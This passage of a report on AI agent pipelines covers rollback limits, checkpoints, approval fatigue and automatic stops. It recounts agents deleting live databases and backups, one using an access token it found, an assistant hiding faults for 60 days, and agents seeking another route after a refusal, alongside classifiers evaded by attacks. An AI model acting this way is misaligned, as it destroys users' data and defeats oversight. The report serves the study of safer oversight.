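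None of the 38 systems offered compensation for actions an agent had already taken in outside services. Research on agent memory has the same gap. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and rollback of outside effects was even rarer. A shop that wanted the saga above would probably have to write the compensating steps itself.

### The loss of a course platform

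On 26 February 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer using the agent, describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes computing resources according to written instructions. Terraform records which resources exist in a file called the state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put this website in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, although the agent, Claude Code, had advised him to keep them separate.

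1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore acted as if nothing existed and started creating duplicates.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
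5. The agent then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command because it would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network and the servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings. The command also deleted its automated backups, because the request to AWS covered them.

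AWS staff found one snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. He had to pay for a higher level of support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. Fortune (2026) also reports that he recovered the data with AWS's help.

Several faults interacted in a way Grigorev had not anticipated, and the old state file he supplied to help with the clean-up made the problem worse. But an experienced engineer could have predicted that the destroy command would delete everything listed in the file. The shared setup gave one command access to both websites and the backups.

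The nine-second deletion described earlier exposed a similar weakness. It happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and was hosted by Railway. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. People who deleted data through Railway's website could undo it for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used the API. The deletion extended to the backups, which then appeared unavailable. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway says it recovered all the data, and it now delays every deletion, including that of backups, by 48 hours.

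If one credential can delete both the live data and every backup, more backups add little protection, much as adding agents does not remove the risk from a model they all share. Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform and restores a copy of the database every night to check that it works. A 48-hour delay would have been long enough to undo a deletion that people noticed the same day, but not a fault like the one Wu's assistant hid for 60 days. The undo period therefore has to be longer than the time it takes to detect the fault.

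### Connections that undo misses

A sandbox protects only what it separates from the outside. In the Hugging Face incident, agents reached the internet through the software store that supplied their sandboxes. A test run may also email real customers if the shop's sandbox contains the real password for its email service. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Cordon's guarantees cover only actions it can observe, which excludes some outside tools.

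Other agents may also act on the bad state before anyone restores the good one. Suppose the shop's goods sell at 20 cents for a day. A stock agent responds to the rush of orders by buying more from the supplier, and a bookkeeping agent records the low takings. Restoring the checkout code doesn't reverse the purchase or correct the books, so someone has to find every effect of the fault and undo or compensate for each one separately. The longer a fault goes undetected, the more people and agents act on it, so the irreversible share in the formula is likely to rise.

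Atomix limits this problem by making later work on the same resource wait until earlier work has finished. The later work starts again if the information it relied on has changed by then. This only covers agents that use Atomix, and outsiders can still see a reservation before Atomix cancels it.

Restoring an old state can also destroy work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a legitimate later edit, and then restored the original. This erased the later edit in all eight tests. A method that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict. In a similar database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row that somebody had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a check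 that only compared it with the original would have passed.

Users have had the same trouble. Hapuarachchi cites a user who told the coding agent Aider to undo a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. With another agent, Kilo Code, the undo command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents.

### Taking more risk because undo exists

People may also give agents more freedom if they can undo the agents' actions. Sagan warned that backups could have a similar effect on the operators of hazardous systems. Suppose rollback repairs 80 per cent of harmful actions. If the shop responds by letting its agents take five times as many actions of the same kind, the same number of harmful actions will remain unrepaired, and the shop will have more repairs to make.

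There is little direct evidence that this happens with agents. Grigorev admits that he relied too heavily on the agent and on backups that he assumed existed but had not fully tested restoring. That fits the concern, but he does not say he would have been more careful without backups, and one case cannot show how common this behaviour is. After the deletion, he stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and he now reviews every plan and carries out every destructive action himself.

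## Human checkpoints

Grigorev's new rule is a human checkpoint because it requires the agent to wait for a person before continuing. How much this helps depends on what the person can see and how likely they are to recognise a fault.

### Four kinds of checkpoint

| Checkpoint | What the person sees | How long the pipeline waits | Faults that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | One command at a time | At every step, until the person answers | Commands that look routine, or that do harm only in combination |
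| Approval at commit points | A plan or a finished batch of work | Once per batch | Faults that the summary leaves out |
| Escalation on exceptions | Only the cases that a rule or a model flags | Only after a flag | Any fault that raises no flag |
| Review afterwards | The result, and perhaps a log | Not at all | All of them at first, since the person can only limit or repair the harm |

The online shop's 20-cent price could have got past the first three checkpoints. A manager approving every action would have seen an ordinary deployment command. At the commit point, the manager would have seen tidy code and passing tests. No test failed, so there would have been no exception to review. A bookkeeper reviewing the day's takings would probably have noticed the price, but only after customers had bought the goods.

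Reviewers see the least when they approve commands one at a time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had too little information because the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

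Developers can match checkpoints to the risk of each action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk browsing, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval.

### How many faults a reviewer catches

The share of faults that a checkpoint catches is roughly:

*share of items inspected × chance of noticing a fault in an inspected item*

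This assumes that faults are equally common in the items nobody inspects. Extra work can lower either factor.

Suppose a programmer at the shop spends four hours a day reviewing 40 code changes, or six minutes each. Two of the 40 contain a serious fault. The programmer needs two minutes to work out what a change is for, and each minute after that adds 15 percentage points to the chance of noticing a fault. The agents then start producing 80 changes a day, with four faults among them, and the programmer still has four hours to review them.

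| Changes per day | Time spent | Share inspected | Chance of noticing | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 minutes on each | 100% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 3 minutes on each | 100% | 15% | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 80 | 6 minutes on half | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 2.8 |

By hurrying through every change, the programmer catches half as many faults as before and misses more than four times as many. The shop would still record every change as reviewed by a person. Reading half the changes properly would catch twice as many faults as hurrying through them all, and even more if the programmer chose the riskiest half. This result depends on the two minutes of preparation. Without them, halving the time might only halve the chance of noticing a fault, and the number caught would stay the same.

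The position of a checkpoint matters too. Suppose ten stages come before a release and faults are equally likely at each. If people check the output of each of the first five stages and notice half of the faults there, they catch only a quarter of all faults, because they don't check the last five stages. If they instead checked only the finished work, just before the release, they would catch half of all faults at the same detection rate, and would do better than the five early checks at any rate above a quarter. They could also still prevent an irreversible action at that point.

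Early checks mainly save work, since a late correction leaves more to redo. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models this by placing confirmations where they would minimise the expected time to finish a task correctly. In a test with 48 people, 81 per cent preferred confirmations along the way to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54 per cent less time. The model counts a mistake as lost time, so a developer would need a separate rule for mistakes that can't be fixed by redoing the work.

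### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's requests for permission to act.

If only 3 per cent of the commands deserved rejection, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they examine plans more closely than commands. But they may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, and choosing an approach takes a different skill from spotting danger.

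In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that treated such approvals as signs of trust would ask for permission even less often, although users may only have been tired or rushed.

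A pipeline can also be deliberately designed to ask people for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84 per cent. The figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### What happens when the volume grows

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review. It warns that saturation can set in unnoticed long before a failure gets through.

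The most detailed record of such a change comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged code changes per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company took until the tenth month to reach its goal. By then the volume of proposed changes was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to handle.

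| Share of proposed changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Because the volume had also tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 per cent of the original volume to 32 per cent of 3.1 times that volume. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

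The share of changes that the company merged stayed roughly flat, and so did the share that reversed earlier work. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they explain that it is weak evidence. A steady merge rate means little once review has become more lenient, and counting reversals misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, including any fault that nobody has found. The study therefore shows a large fall in the share of items inspected, but it can't show how many more faults got through. It also covers only one company, which put no limit on spending for AI tools.

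*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a broader survey of 224 organisations, found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat AI-assisted changes. For people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent, but only to 40 per cent among repositories active throughout the period.

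*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and the number of comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period. The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

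The median time before a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. The researchers think much of this was probably time in a queue. If so, the checkpoint was causing longer delays without more inspection.

### What people miss

Researchers can measure how often people notice a fault only if they know the fault is there. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check that uses a model to classify each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

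The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check allowed, so adding a person after the check would have raised the total caught from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. They might have been more careful with a live database. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the commands were meant to be obvious and even testers early in a session missed most of them.

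People struggle with less obvious faults even when they are not answering dozens of prompts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), 12 people supervised an agent that was comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket because it could not find it. Three of those six people noticed the guess, but none of the three found the correct total.

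Human reviewers can accept wrong AI advice even without time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, then saw AI advice. In about 7 per cent of 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. This happened about as often with time pressure as without it, although the resulting errors seemed larger under pressure.

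The experts showed automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. A lighter workload would reduce approval fatigue, but it may do little to help a reviewer who finds the agent's answer convincing.

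### Delay or another confused operator

Perrow's theory gives reasons both for and against human checkpoints. A checkpoint adds the delay that a tightly coupled pipeline lacks, which can give a person time to stop a fault before it does harm. But that person may have to judge a system state they can't understand, as the crew at Three Mile Island did. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), this problem gets worse as automated systems become more capable, because it becomes harder for a person to step in reliably.

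In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) lean towards the second reading. They observed meetings and conducted interviews at a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. Researchers there examined each agent's output and records after it had finished. The fieldwork shows in detail why oversight is hard, but it does not measure how often people miss faults.

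In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all, and that fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed. Only a review of the agent's work process showed that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A person approving the final figures would have had no reason to object.

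Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know the agent's limits, can observe its work and can control it. Developers often provide a pause button or an approval prompt without helping people understand the agent's limits or see what it is doing, because these controls are easier to build. A person who has only these controls may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for harm they could do little to prevent.

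The evidence on missed faults supports the second reading for prompts about single commands. The first reading can still hold when a reviewer has few decisions to make and good evidence for each. Limiting what the reviewer can do also makes confusion less dangerous. Unlike the crew at Three Mile Island, a reviewer who can only approve or hold a release can do little harm by holding it, as long as the old checkout still works.

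### What makes a state understandable

A complete record is seldom enough for a human reviewer. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72 per cent of failed runs contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A checkpoint that showed the reviewer the contradiction would be more useful than one that showed the whole log.

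It helps to show reviewers something they already know how to check by eye. The biology laboratory's lead researcher checked another analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so he could tell that something was wrong if the two lines didn't, without following the agent's steps. But the plot can still look right when every label is off by one video frame, which can happen if the agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

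The form of a summary also affects what people notice. In a second small study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people finished work in different formats. People recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is rough, but several people said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. In a third study, a new display that built on the list helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and it made them more confident when they missed an error. How clear people find a display may therefore be a poor measure of how well it works.

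At the shop, the prompt "All tests passed. Release?" gives the manager nothing to judge. A better screen would show that a $20 order led to a 20-cent charge, that the test replies were a year old, and that the shop could not easily recover goods sold at the wrong price. The manager could judge this without reading any code. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

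The evidence should also come from a source other than the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists an independent basis for judgement and the power to stop the action among the things a checkpoint needs. People can sometimes provide that basis. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while people checked whether the results made physical sense.

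### When an automatic stop is better

An automatic stop is usually better than a human checkpoint when a developer can describe the danger in advance, the pipeline moves too fast for a person, and stopping leaves the system in a safe state. The shop could automatically block any release in which the charge for a test order differs from the price. A person would add nothing to that comparison and might approve the release despite a mismatch.

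Anthropic's automatic check shows that a stop can also cover dangers harder to reduce to a simple rule. It still missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands, but this was far fewer than the testers missed, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. In a separate test, it missed 7 per cent of attacks designed to get past it, even after improvements.

People remain useful for finding faults that nobody has described in advance, and a person discovered most of the silent failures in Wu's assistant. People also have to decide what counts as correct when the request leaves it open. At the aquarium, for example, prices varied from day to day, and the people who noticed disagreed about how to handle this, which no automatic check could have resolved.

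Automatic checks and human review can work together. Anthropic's agent goes back to asking the user after the automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given how few dangerous commands its testers caught, that advice is likely to help only if such reviews are rare and the reviewer sees the effects of a change as well as the command.

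A stop must also block the result, not just one way of reaching it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a person refuses permission. If the manager refuses a release but the coding agent can still copy files to the live servers, it may make the same change that way without asking again.
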